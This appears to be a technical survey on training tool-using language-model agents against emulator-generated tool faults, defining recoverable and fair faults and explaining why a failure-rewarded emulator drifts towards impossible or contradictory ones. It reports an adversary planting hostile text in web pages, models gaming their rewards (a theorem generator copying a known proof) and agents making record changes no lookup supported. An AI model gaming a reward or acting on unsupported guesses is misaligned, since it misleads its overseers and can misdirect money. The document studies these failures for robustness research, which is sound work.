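# Keeping adversarially generated tool faults recoverable and fair

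## Agents, emulated tools and injected faults

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task over many steps by calling tools, which are software functions that search a database, read a file, send a message or move money. Tools can fail because a server goes down or a request times out, and occasionally they return a response that looks normal but is wrong. Developers can train agents to handle such failures by building them into the training tasks. One way to produce many failures is to have a second language model, the emulator, simulate the tools and invent the faults. However, an emulator rewarded when the agent fails tends to drift towards faults that no agent could recover from. Researchers have proposed several remedies, most of them first developed for other settings, such as simulated users, games and generated practice environments.

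### How an agent works and how it learns

An agent that handles customer service for a shop might have to refund an order. It starts with the customer's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model writes some private reasoning and then either a reply or a tool call, such as an order lookup with the order number as its argument. The tool runs, its response is added to the record of the conversation, and the model reads the longer record and chooses again. *CM2* (Zhang, Song et al., 2026), a method for training such agents, formalises the loop this way.

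The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has seen so far. In a language model, the weights encode this rule, which gives each possible action a probability. The policy's dependence on what the agent has seen matters a good deal for faults. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training environments, describes the agent's world as a partially observable process, in which there is a true state that each action may change and that the agent learns about only through observations. For example, the shop's database holds the real price of the order, but the agent has only the price that the lookup returned.

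A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first message until the agent stops or reaches a step limit. A grader, which some papers call a verifier, then decides whether the rollout completed the task. The grader may be a short program that compares the shop's records with those a correct refund would leave, or another language model that reads the transcript. Zhang and colleagues use a model and give it a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each turn of the conversation, because they expect yes-or-no answers to be more consistent than scores on a scale.

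Reinforcement learning turns the scores into changes in the weights. Actions from high-scoring rollouts become more probable and actions from low-scoring ones less so. The awkward part is deciding what counts as high, since half marks may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an extra network to predict the score and reinforces the agent for beating the prediction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the extra network. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the group's own average serves as the yardstick. As Li and colleagues give the formula, rollout *i* with score $r_i$ receives the advantage

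$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage multiplies the update for every token the model wrote in that rollout, and a clipping rule limits how much any one update can move the policy.

Suppose eight rollouts attempt the refund, two succeed with a score of 1, and six fail with a score of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If six succeed and two fail, each success gets about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task, however much computing time the rollouts took.

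In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained retail customer-service agents on tasks with injected tool faults. They reported that 38% of their training tasks would have had no variation in reward if they had rewarded only completed tasks. They added partial credit for required actions the agent had carried out.

### Language models that play the tools

All of this takes many tool calls. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight rollouts on each of 16,384 prompts and went through the set twice, for a total of about 260,000 rollouts. Live services are a bad fit for that volume, and Yue and colleagues cite their cost, instability and privacy risks. Hand-written replicas avoid those problems, but someone has to write and maintain one for every tool.

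A language model can stand in for a real tool. An early example is ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues presented in 2023 in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. It was designed for safety testing rather than training. According to Zhang and colleagues, it showed that an emulated sandbox can expose risky agent behaviour without real tool infrastructure.

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates emulation well. The emulator's prompt contains the tool specifications, the expected response format, the conversation so far and one sample rollout. In the paper's example, the agent asks for a customer's account details, but the emulator has no record of them. The emulator works out what a sensible record should contain, keeps it consistent with a reservation mentioned earlier, and makes up the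 rest (an email address, a birth date and a credit card).

By 2025 and 2026, researchers were using emulated tools to train agents. Li, Inan and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini both to simulate the tools and to assign the final reward of 1 or 0. Zhang and colleagues emulated more than 5,000 tools. They replayed a recorded response when the agent's call exactly matched a recorded call, and had a model write the response otherwise. *GTM* (2025) describes a general-purpose tool simulator that replaces the charge for each API call with the cost of running the simulator.

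Skills learned with emulated tools carry over to tools made of ordinary code. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks with coded tools, Zhang and colleagues' agent, trained with reinforcement learning in the emulated environment, scored about eight points higher than versions trained only by imitation. That experiment measured general tool use and included no deliberate faults.

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), which uses a small model with 8 billion parameters to simulate both the tools and the user, argues that the emulator need not be very accurate. If a simulated weather service reports light rain in Seattle on a day that was dry, the agent can still learn to choose the right tool, pass the right city and read the right field. The argument is persuasive for learning to call tools but much weaker for learning to survive faults, because there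 the agent has to learn the difference between right and wrong values, and the emulator's accidental errors add faults that nobody planned.

Such slips are common. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models a tool's code, its current data and a call, and asked for the tool's response and the resulting changes to the data. When the call changed nothing, the models got the data right at least 97% of the time. When it changed one or two items, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the correct response text in 80% of cases but the correct data in only 22%. Exact matching is a harsh test, since some results depend on information, such as clock times, that the stored data may not include. Still, the gap is worrying for anyone who trains agents on emulated tools, because an agent may read that a refund went through when the emulator's data doesn't reflect it.

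### Explicit and silent faults

A fault is a tool response or an outage that departs from what the working tool would have done. An explicit fault is an obvious failure, such as a timeout, a permission error, or a refusal because too many requests have arrived (a rate limit). A silent fault looks like a normal response. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a response that is well formed and has status code 200, which means success on the web, but contains a wrong number.

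Chen and colleagues use nine kinds of fault. Six are explicit: timeouts, rate limits, server errors, authentication errors, malformed responses and schema drift, where the tool's expected format has changed. Three are silent: partial data, stale values and factual errors. In their set-up, an explicit fault stops the call from running, so the shop's records don't change. A silent fault lets the call run normally and alters only what the agent reads. With a real timeout, by contrast, the request can reach the server and take effect even though the answer never comes back.

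Agents notice explicit errors much more often than plausible wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected a single fault into each of many multi-step tasks and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials after an explicit error and in 58.8% after a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, since agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. Adding a line to the prompt asking the agent to check each result made no difference to detection.

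*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a tighter comparison, using 167 test cases built from real e-commerce workflows. Each case has three versions that are identical up to one tool result, which is correct, silently wrong or an open failure. Across ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, success rates were 72% to 83% with the correct value, 51% to 56% with the open failure and 28% to 40% with the silent error. Repeating the original call would have returned the right value, but few agents tried. Agents noticed 21% to 34% of the silent errors by the study's stricter standard, which required them to both identify the anomaly and act on it.

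In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents also passed the wrong value to a later tool call after 42.2% of silent failures. They never passed on the error message this way after explicit failures.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) varies how long a fault lasts independently of how visible it is, so a fault of either kind may affect only one call or persist for the whole task. An agent can overcome a brief fault by trying again, but a lasting one forces it to find another way to complete the task, if one exists.

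### Fixed lists and faults that adapt

Most work on tool faults draws them from a fixed list. Chen and colleagues sample from their nine kinds at set rates, leaving 60% of ordinary calls without faults. Zhu and colleagues write the faulty response in advance, so every model gets the same one. Yue and colleagues use a rule-based layer in their simulator to inject rate limits and network failures. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) catalogued more than 55 example failures with a recovery for each, and trained agents by imitation on over 50,000 rollouts that included failures and repairs.

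Training on such lists helps. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate of Chen and colleagues' smaller agent under faults from 20.1% to 26.4% on retail tasks held out from training. The agent did not have the memory of past recoveries that they sometimes supply at run time. The gains in *PALADIN* look larger, and one model's recovery rate rose from about 24% to 90%, but part of that comes from looking up the catalogue at run time. Without the lookup, the rate was 61%.

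A fixed list of faults does not change as the agent improves. Li, Jin and colleagues argue that, with fixed training data in general, material that is too hard destabilises learning, and the model soon stops learning from material that has become easy. An emulator can instead choose faults based on what the current agent does badly.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a partly adversarial approach, for testing agents rather than training them. A language model writes the disturbances, and an optimisation procedure rewrites that model's instructions to lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the task solvable. The instructions then stay fixed while other agents are tested. On τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks, the resulting tool faults cut GPT-5.2's score from 0.81 to 0.61.

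Some systems for related problems adapt fully to the agent. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains web agents inside an emulated web, against an adversary that plants hostile text in the pages they read. It saves several clean runs of a task the agent can usually complete, replays each one up to a step the adversary chooses, and inserts the text there. The adversary earns its reward only if a run that passed before now fails. The agent then trains on a mixture of new attacks, old attacks and clean tasks, and the cycle repeats. *GenEnv* (2025) adapts whole tasks to the agent's recent performance, aiming for a target band of difficulty. Neither system uses an emulator to invent tool faults, though planting text in a page is close to falsifying a tool response.

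### Six faults in one refund

One small task can illustrate most of the distinctions made later. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund on the order. The agent can look up orders by order number or by the customer's email address, and it has a refund call that takes an order number and an amount. Neither lookup shows whether a refund has gone out. The task specifies that the customer bought the lamp and is due a full refund, but not the price, which the agent has to find. The lamp cost $84, and the grader checks the shop's records at the end for one refund of $84 on that order.

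- Fault A: the lookup by order number times out once. The next call works.
- Fault B: the lookup by order number stays down for the whole task. The lookup by email works and returns the same order.
- Fault C: every lookup is down for the whole task.
- Fault D: the lookup returns a total of $48. The lookup by email repeats that figure, and nothing else the agent can read contains the right one.
- Fault E: the lookup works, but the refund call times out. The money may or may not have moved, and no tool shows which.
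- Fault F: the lookup returns the order with another person's name as the buyer. The task still describes the customer as the buyer, and the grader still checks for the $84 refund.

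## What makes a fault recoverable and what makes it fair

In the refund example, an agent can get past fault A with one extra call, so if it fails there, it has made a mistake. Fault C leaves the agent no way to learn the price, so it may fail despite doing everything right. Faults D, E and F are harder to sort and require two definitions. A fault is recoverable if an agent can still complete the task, and fair if a failure would be the agent's own doing.

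### A threshold for recovery

Let $\theta$ stand for a particular fault in a particular task, and let $V(\pi, \theta)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ completes that task. The fault is recoverable if

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi, \theta) \ge \lambda$$

where $\Pi$ contains only policies that choose each action from what the agent can see and that finish within the step limit. The threshold $\lambda$ is the success rate the designer demands.

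Whether a fault is recoverable depends on the step limit as much as the threshold. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tests agents on 30 tasks in which each retry has a 50% chance of clearing a temporary fault, such as a timeout or a locked database. If retrying were the only way forward, three retries would succeed with probability $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%, and four with probability 93.75%. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the fault would be recoverable for an agent with four spare calls but not for one with three.

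The threshold comes from Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*. They studied robots and small games in which an agent trains against an adversary that changes the environment to lower the agent's score. In their motivating example, a warehouse robot's adversary might put items out of reach or block a hallway permanently. They call a variation of the environment $\lambda$-feasible if a policy trained for that variation can reach an expected return of at least $\lambda$, where the return is the total reward over one attempt. The adversary receives a large penalty for choosing a variation that isn't $\lambda$-feasible.

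One of their games shows what the penalty does. The adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of them locked, and the agent loses points if it reaches for the bowl and fails. The agent learns never to try when there is no penalty, but with $\lambda = 1$ and a penalty of 500, the adversary does best by choosing the harder of the two open cabinets, and the agent learns always to try.

Lanier and colleagues treated $\lambda$ as a return, not a probability. They set it to −10 in a grid world where the agent lost one point per step and 15 for stepping into lava, and tried values from −1,000 to 1,000 for a simulated running robot. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting $\lambda$ to the lowest average return expected from an optimal agent in deployment. If a grader gives 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, with no discount for later rewards, the expected return is the probability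 of success, so $\lambda$ becomes a minimum success rate.

### Ruling out lucky guesses

The inequality has a loophole because it lets the designer pick a different policy for each fault. For example, the policy "refund $84 whatever happens" uses no information, hidden or otherwise, yet it completes the task under fault D and even under fault C.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes a similar difficulty with a pair of T-shaped mazes. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, and the agent can't tell which maze it is in. For each maze, some policy reaches the goal every time, but no single policy does so in both.

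A stricter definition closes the loophole:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \min_{\theta' \in C(\theta)} V(\pi, \theta') \ge \lambda$$

Here $C(\theta)$ contains $\theta$ and every situation that differs from it in some hidden fact but gives the same results for every lookup available to the agent. One policy now has to work in all of them. Under fault D, the agent reads a price of $48, as it would if the lamp really had cost $48, and a policy that always refunds $84 would fail in that case. In the mazes, the best policy is to toss a coin, which wins each maze half the time, so the pair fails any threshold above 0.5. A designer who knows how common each situation is could use a weighted average instead of the minimum.

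### Four meanings of "solvable"

People who call a faulty task solvable may mean that it is winnable, recoverable, within the current agent's reach or realistic. A task can easily have some of these properties but not others.

A task is winnable if some sequence of actions would complete it. The task with fault D is winnable, because a script that already knows the price can refund $84. The fault is still unrecoverable, because nothing the agent can see indicates that the correct amount is $84 rather than $48.

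A fault can be recoverable but beyond the current agent's ability. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) made an airline tool report that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't. An agent could discover this by reading the reservation back. GPT-5.6 Luna did so before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in none of its 30. Anyone who judged the fault from DeepSeek's rollouts alone would wrongly conclude that it couldn't be detected. The experiment didn't measure whether agents that found the evidence went on to finish the task.

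Agents can also cope with unrealistic faults. Few language models would struggle with a lookup that returned the order total in Roman numerals, but a shop is unlikely to have one. And many realistic faults, such as an outage of every lookup, are impossible for any agent to recover from. Estimating how often a fault occurs in real tools requires records of incidents. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) matches its faults to incidents found in 1,774 code repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

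### What fairness requires

Recoverability concerns only whether the agent can pass. A fault can leave a way to pass and still punish sensible conduct, which is why training needs fairness as well. A fault is fair if it meets these conditions:

- It does not contradict the user's request.
- It does not break the tool's stated behaviour without leaving evidence that the agent could check.
- The grader still rewards the right outcome.

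Wang and colleagues keep their disturbed tasks solvable so that they can attribute a failure to the agent's fragility rather than to an invalid task. One of their sample tool faults changes a passenger's baggage allowance from one bag to three and the cabin from economy to first class. If the passenger has asked how many bags to bring, the task stays valid only if the agent can find the true allowance elsewhere.

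He and colleagues define what counts as evidence against a false tool response. The evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty one, concern the same item and the same request, and be unaltered by the injected fault. Together with what the agent already knows about the task and tools, it must be enough to contradict the false statement. They include a fault in their test only after recording a series of permitted calls that gives the agent such evidence before it first uses the false value.

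This standard excludes some things that look like evidence. A difference between an order's total and the current catalogue price doesn't prove a fault, because no rule requires the two to match. For example, a shop page listing the lamp at $84 wouldn't expose the false $48 in fault D, since the customer might have bought the lamp on sale.

The standard requires the recorded calls to reveal the fault, but not to complete the task. An agent that finds two equally authoritative records in conflict knows that one is wrong but may have no way to tell which. A fault can also be hard to detect even when the evidence is available. In one set of cases, He and colleagues moved the return date of a round trip to before the outbound flight and left both dates in the same response. Agents relied on the impossible date in all 149 runs.

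The condition about the grader resembles one from benchmark design. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) recommends that success on a task be equivalent to having the ability under test, and that a positive grade be equivalent to success. A fault can break either equivalence even when the grader's code stays the same. In *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing*, researchers kept the task and the reward fixed but disabled lookups that an airline agent needed to justify changing a record. Some agents still completed the task by making changes that no successful lookup supported. A grader that compares only the final records would pass those runs. In the refund example, it would pass an agent that guessed $84 while every lookup was down.

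### Sorting the six faults

| Fault | Recoverable? | Fair? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one timeout | Yes | Yes | The next call works |
| B: one lookup stays down | Yes | Yes | The lookup by email returns the same order |
| C: every lookup stays down | No | Only if the grader credits an honest report | The errors are truthful, but the price is out of reach |
| D: every source shows $48 | No | No | The agent can't discover the true price |
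| E: the refund call times out | No, for any threshold above one half | No | The message is truthful, but luck decides the grade |
| F: the record names another buyer | Yes | No | The record contradicts the request, and the grader penalises caution |

A fault can be unrecoverable and still honest. In Fault C, the tools correctly report that they are down. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) lists stopping and reporting as the correct response to a lasting outage of this kind. The problem is the shop's grader, which accepts only a refund of $84.

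Fault F is recoverable but unfair. An agent passes if it follows the task description, ignores the name on the record and refunds $84, but fails if it notices the mismatch and declines to pay. Training on this fault would teach agents to send refunds to people whose names aren't on the order, which fraudsters could exploit. The designer could repair it by making refusal the passing outcome, or by adding a gift note to the order that explains the second name.

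Fault D is hard to defend as fair because the agent cannot detect the wrong price. An agent that double-checks by email reads $48 again and fails, as does an agent that never checks. The fault therefore doesn't reward caution, even though real databases do contain wrong prices. The only rollouts that pass are those that refund $84 for no reason, and reinforcement learning would make such guesses more likely.

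He and colleagues ran a version of this comparison with the suppressed reservation change. Agents relied on the false report in 47 of 56 pairs of runs when the stored record could expose it, and in all 56 when the researchers made the record match the report. Because agents failed most of the time even when they could have checked, a high failure rate is a poor guide to whether a fault is fair. The designer has to look at what evidence was available to the agent.

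A false tool result that the agent can't detect can still be fair if the grader requires no more than the evidence supports. The grader could accept a refund of $48, or give credit for telling the customer which record the figure came from. The fault would then test honest reporting instead of recovery. To keep it as a test of recovery, the designer could add a payment record showing a charge of $84 and a shop rule that payment records settle disputes. The agent could then recover with one extra lookup, so it would be fair to require the correct refund.

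### Actions that may already have happened

A timeout means only that no answer arrived, so Fault E contains no false information. As Li explains, the request may never have run, it may have run and the reply got lost, or it may still be on its way. An agent that repeats the refund succeeds if the request never ran and pays the customer twice if it did. If the agent repeats the refund with probability $q$, it succeeds with probability $q$ if the money hadn't moved and $1-q$ if it had, and the smaller of these can't exceed one half.

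A tool that listed past refunds would usually solve the problem, but not if the original request is still in transit. Li proves this for actions that take effect again each time they run. Consider any policy that acts only on what it observes and always completes the task within some time $T$ when the original request never ran, which requires sending the request again. If the original is instead delayed for longer than $T$ plus any lag in the records, the agent observes the same things and sends the request again, and the original later takes effect too.

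In Li's experiments, six leading models duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when only the reply was lost, and in 56% when the request was still on its way. Waiting helps if the delay is short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking completed the action exactly once in 99% of episodes. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, software that waited an hour did so in only 84%. The definition of recoverable should therefore include the time allowed, as well as the step limit.

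Whether an agent can recover from a fault often depends on the tool's design. Refunds in Li's simulated billing service are idempotent, meaning that repeating one has no further effect, so an agent there could recover from fault E by calling again. Other actions can carry an idempotency key, a label that stops the service from carrying out the same request more than once. Offering keys on every action that needed one cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. An operator who can see what happened would also make fault E recoverable, and in the simulation leading models usually asked the operator when they had no way to check.

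### When a step cannot be taken back

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 business workflows to test how agents recover from failures, and sorts the effects of tool calls by whether they can be undone. A reversible effect, such as a release tag on a code project, can be removed. A compensatable effect stays in the history, but a further action can offset it, as a refund offsets a charge. An irreversible effect, such as an urgent page to an engineer on call, can be neither removed nor offset.

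Suppose the connection drops while an agent is sending that page. The agent can safely resend the page if it hadn't gone out, but if it had, a second attempt pages the engineer twice, which no later action can undo. In the main experiment of Sah and colleagues, the connection always dropped after the action had taken effect, and simple retrying failed in all 80 paging runs.

The same pattern held across twelve workflows with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 as the agents. Simple retrying recovered 78% of runs when the failure came before the action and 21% when it came after. Both percentages count only cases where the agent could do the task when there was no fault.

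Whether a fault is recoverable therefore depends on the point in the rollout, and the maximum in the definition has to be taken given what has already happened. In a milder version of fault D, the lookup returns $48 once and $84 on every later call. The agent can recover by repeating the lookup before it issues the refund. Once it has refunded $48, it can't recover, because the grader requires a single refund of $84 and the tools can't cancel the first payment. The agent is still responsible for that failure, since it could have recovered when the fault occurred. It wouldn't be responsible if the emulator returned the correct price only after the refund was issued.

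Whether a compensating action counts as recovery depends on the grader. A $36 top-up would satisfy the customer but still fail the refund task. Li's measure of exactly-once success is equally strict. An agent that charges a customer twice and refunds one charge fails, because the customer was still charged twice.

However, the three classes don't rank faults by difficulty. Sah and colleagues found that simple retrying recovered 33% of runs with compensatable effects and 48% of runs with irreversible ones. The irreversible class contained just two workflows. One was the page, where every retry failed. The other sent notifications to several systems and used idempotency keys, and all 74 of its runs recovered.

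### Realistic faults and useful faults

One objection to keeping faults fair is that real tools often fail unfairly. Prices are wrong in every system at once, payment services stop responding mid-transaction, and records name the wrong person. An agent trained only on recoverable faults may learn that persistence always works, which is dangerous for software that moves money. Wang and colleagues draw their disturbances from logs of real use and argue for exposing agents to such noise in training as well as in tests.

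The objection is right about tests that estimate how often an agent will fail in practice. A company that wants to know how often its agent will send wrong refunds needs faults in roughly the proportions that occur in real use, including those no agent could recover from. In a test that compares how skilfully agents recover, unfair faults only add noise. Researchers can also report results for each kind of fault separately. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), for example, evaluates wrong but plausible outputs separately from faults that a system can detect.

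In training, a fault is useful only if better conduct earns a higher reward. A fault that makes every rollout fail teaches the agent nothing, however realistic it is. Unfair faults can be worse because they may reward the wrong conduct.

Training need not leave out every unrecoverable fault. Lanier and colleagues give two grounds for ignoring infeasible variations: either the real environment is always feasible, or the designer doesn't care what the agent does when it isn't. A warehouse robot with no path to its shelf fits the second. Fault C fits neither, because real lookups go down, and a shop would much rather have an agent that reports the outage than one that makes up a price. Honest but unrecoverable faults like C could be worth training on if the grader gave credit for stopping. Faults D and F, with their present grader, would teach the agent to guess and to be careless about who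 gets the money.

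## Why rewarding agent failure favours impossible faults

An emulator that picks faults at random will now and then hit on one like fault C, which no agent can overcome. If the emulator instead learns from a reward for making the agent fail, fault C becomes the best choice available to it. The simplest such reward is 1 minus the agent's success rate:

$$r(\theta) = 1 - V(\pi, \theta)$$

Researchers already use rewards of this kind on other tasks. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) give exactly this reward to a language model for writing questions that the same model, in a second role, must answer with a search engine. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) have one model both write instructions and follow them. The reward for the role that writes the instructions is the negative of the average score of the role that follows them.

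### The argument step by step

The case against this reward runs as follows:

1. The emulator's reward for a fault is 1 minus the agent's success rate under that fault.
2. Every agent has a success rate of 0 under an impossible fault, so the emulator earns 1, the most it can ever earn.
3. As the agent improves, the emulator earns less from recoverable faults, but it earns just as much from impossible ones.
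4. Training makes the emulator produce highly rewarded faults more often, so it moves towards impossible ones.

Suppose the agent in the refund example succeeds 90% of the time under fault A (one timeout), 30% under fault B (one lookup stays down) and never under fault C (every lookup stays down). The table gives the emulator's rewards before and after the agent learns to handle A perfectly and B most of the time.

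| Fault | Agent's success rate | Emulator's reward | Success rate after more training | Reward after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If the emulator also learns by the group-relative method and tries each fault once, the average reward at the start is 0.6. The advantages are about −1.34 for A, +0.27 for B and +1.07 for C, so training at first makes both B and C more likely. A designer would want more of B, since it is hard but recoverable. Once the agent has improved, the advantages are −0.93, −0.46 and +1.39, so training makes B less likely even though the agent still fails on it one time in five.

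The agent's improvement speeds this up but isn't necessary. Even if the agent never learns, the average reward rises above 0.7 once the emulator chooses only between B and C, and from then on B is below average.

There is some evidence from real tool faults that training an agent reduces the reward for causing recoverable ones. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), an agent trained without faults failed 808 test cases involving temporary errors, and in 47% of those failures it wrote a reply instead of calling a tool again. An agent trained on randomly varied faults failed 702. The improvement is modest, so an emulator could still have earned substantial reward from temporary errors.

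The clearest example of optimisation actually finding the highest-reward choice comes from theorem proving. In *CompassPlay* (2026), a language model wrote practice theorems and received more reward when training on them would push the prover in the same direction as training on a proof it already had. The model's prompt included that proof's theorem. By the 75th iteration, 96% of the practice theorems eligible for reward were near-copies of it. Nobody had told the model to copy the theorem, but copying scored well, so training reinforced it.

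### Why learning stops

Every rollout fails under fault C, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. If the emulator chooses C for nine tasks in ten, nine tenths of the computing time goes on rollouts that can't change the agent.

When every fault the emulator tries earns the maximum reward of 1.0, its own advantages are also zero. The reward then doesn't push it back towards faults the agent could learn from, so training can stall.

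Recoverable faults can also cause a shortage of successful rollouts if there are enough of them. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), researchers made tool calls fail at random during training, with a message that the tool was unavailable. The agent coped with low failure rates, but at 10% its test results were clearly worse on every measure. The researchers attribute this to too few rollouts succeeding to provide a reliable reward, even though a retry would usually have worked. An emulator that aims for failure, instead of failing calls at random, could cause the same shortage much faster.

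Impossible faults also make worst-case scores a poor way to compare agents. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two policies and two environments, the second of which no policy can succeed in. One policy scores 0 in both. The other scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. A designer who looks only at worst cases would choose the policy that scores 0 in both, because the other loses one point in the impossible environment.

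### The drift towards contradiction

An emulator can also earn reward by contradicting the task. Under fault F, the order names another buyer, so a careful agent declines to pay and fails the task, and the emulator receives the full reward of 1.0.

The agent can reduce that reward by learning to ignore the name on the record. But an emulator that writes free text can produce another contradiction, such as a note that the customer has withdrawn the request or that the lamp was never shipped. Each contradiction works by leading a sensible agent to do something the grader doesn't accept.

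Contradictions are harder to spot than outages. Fault C fills the log with error messages, but fault F leaves normal-looking responses followed by a refusal, which looks like the agent's mistake. A careless agent can still complete the task under fault F, so the fault would also pass a simple test of whether any agent can complete it.

Lu and colleagues describe the same loophole for search questions. Their question-writing role starts from a known answer and composes a question to fit it. If the correct answer to that question is actually something else, the grader fails a solver that gets it right. They point out that the question-writing role could win every time by writing such questions, and their method includes a check to prevent this.

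A similar problem can arise in web pages. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) describes training a network to design practice websites. It notes that if the network could place elements freely, it might put a "First Name" label above a box meant for a username, and no agent could tell which to enter. The researchers instead gave the network 40 ready-made page components, which it could combine without creating mismatched labels like this.

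### What happened in mazes and on the web

The best direct evidence comes from unsupervised environment design, a family of methods that automatically generate training environments to suit a learning agent. Dennis and colleagues trained one small neural network to build grid mazes and another, the agent, to find its way through them. The builder placed the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one by one. In one version, the builder's reward was the negative of the agent's score.

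That builder made mazes with unreachable goals. Agents trained on its mazes never learned to solve longer mazes than agents trained on randomly scattered obstacles did. Using populations of builders and agents didn't help.

The researchers then tested the agents on human-designed mazes, with 50 attempts at each. Agents trained against the score-minimising builder solved one maze, Labyrinth, in 10% of attempts and another, Maze, in none. Agents trained on random obstacles solved neither. PAIRED, the paper's own method, rewards the builder for the gap between two agents' scores. Agents trained with it solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%.

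Agents trained on the score-minimising builder's mazes did no worse on the hardest mazes than agents trained on random ones, but they did worse on an easier test with 50 scattered obstacles. They gained little from having an adversary, as one would expect if they could learn nothing from most of its mazes.

In a 2021 web-navigation study, Gur and colleagues argue that an adversary rewarded for minimising the agent's score would make excessively difficult or impossible websites. They did not test this by training such an adversary, but compared their method with PAIRED, random page designs and a fixed schedule of increasing difficulty. The schedule may have caused a similar problem. Its agents did well early on, then got much worse, which the researchers attribute to websites that had become too hard.

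Recent work on language models tends to repeat the argument without testing it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *SPADE* that a pure adversary is free to make environments unsolvable, but they don't include a purely adversarial reward in their comparison.

### Would a language model's sense of realism prevent it?

The maze builders started from random weights, whereas a language model was trained on many real error messages. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model produces at least occasionally, so an emulator that never generates an absurd fault won't learn to use it.

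This protects against nonsense but only weakly against fault C. Outages are common, so a language model asked for a realistic tool failure may well suggest one.

Training can also make generated faults less realistic. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) had a pretrained coding model introduce bugs into working programs and then repair them. The model earned the most for a bug when some repair attempts succeeded and others failed, and was penalised when all failed. Although impossible bugs therefore earned nothing, the model's bugs still became less like those that people write. Its repair rate on human-written bugs rose early in training and later fell. The researchers then added a reward for resembling a set of 900 reference bugs, and mixed those bugs into the repair training. Together, these changes raised the average repair rate by 7 percentage points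 over ordinary self-play.

A more general safeguard is a penalty for straying from the original model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If $q_0(\theta)$ is the original emulator's probability of choosing fault $\theta$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best the emulator can do is to choose each fault with probability

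$$q(\theta) \propto q_0(\theta)\, e^{r(\theta)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original emulator chooses A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%. With a weak penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and the starting rewards in the table, the share of C rises to 34%, then to 98% after the agent improves. With a strong penalty of $\beta = 1$, the share of C stays below 3% throughout. But after the agent improves, that emulator still chooses fault A more than half the time, even though the agent now always survives it. A penalty strong enough to stop the drift towards C also stops most of the adaptation the emulator was trained for.

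Kuba and colleagues say such a penalty prevents the instruction-writing role from producing meaningless text, but some of their runs still degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense" until they added a quality score to both roles' rewards. In their one detailed example, the answering role failed by learning to reply to most requests in Python, so the example isn't evidence that the instruction-writing role drifted.

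Their sample instructions are more suggestive. After 500 iterations, the model generated an ordinary question about Montessori classrooms. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank. But three published samples can't establish a trend, and a model can write a highly rated answer to an impossible request. The quality score also made little difference in the main comparison. Judges preferred answers from the version with the score to the original model's 40.6% of the time, compared with 40.1% for the version with only the KL penalty. The penalty can evidently keep working for a whole training run, at least when the score comes from a model that rates answers rather than from a strict pass or fail.

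### Searching without training

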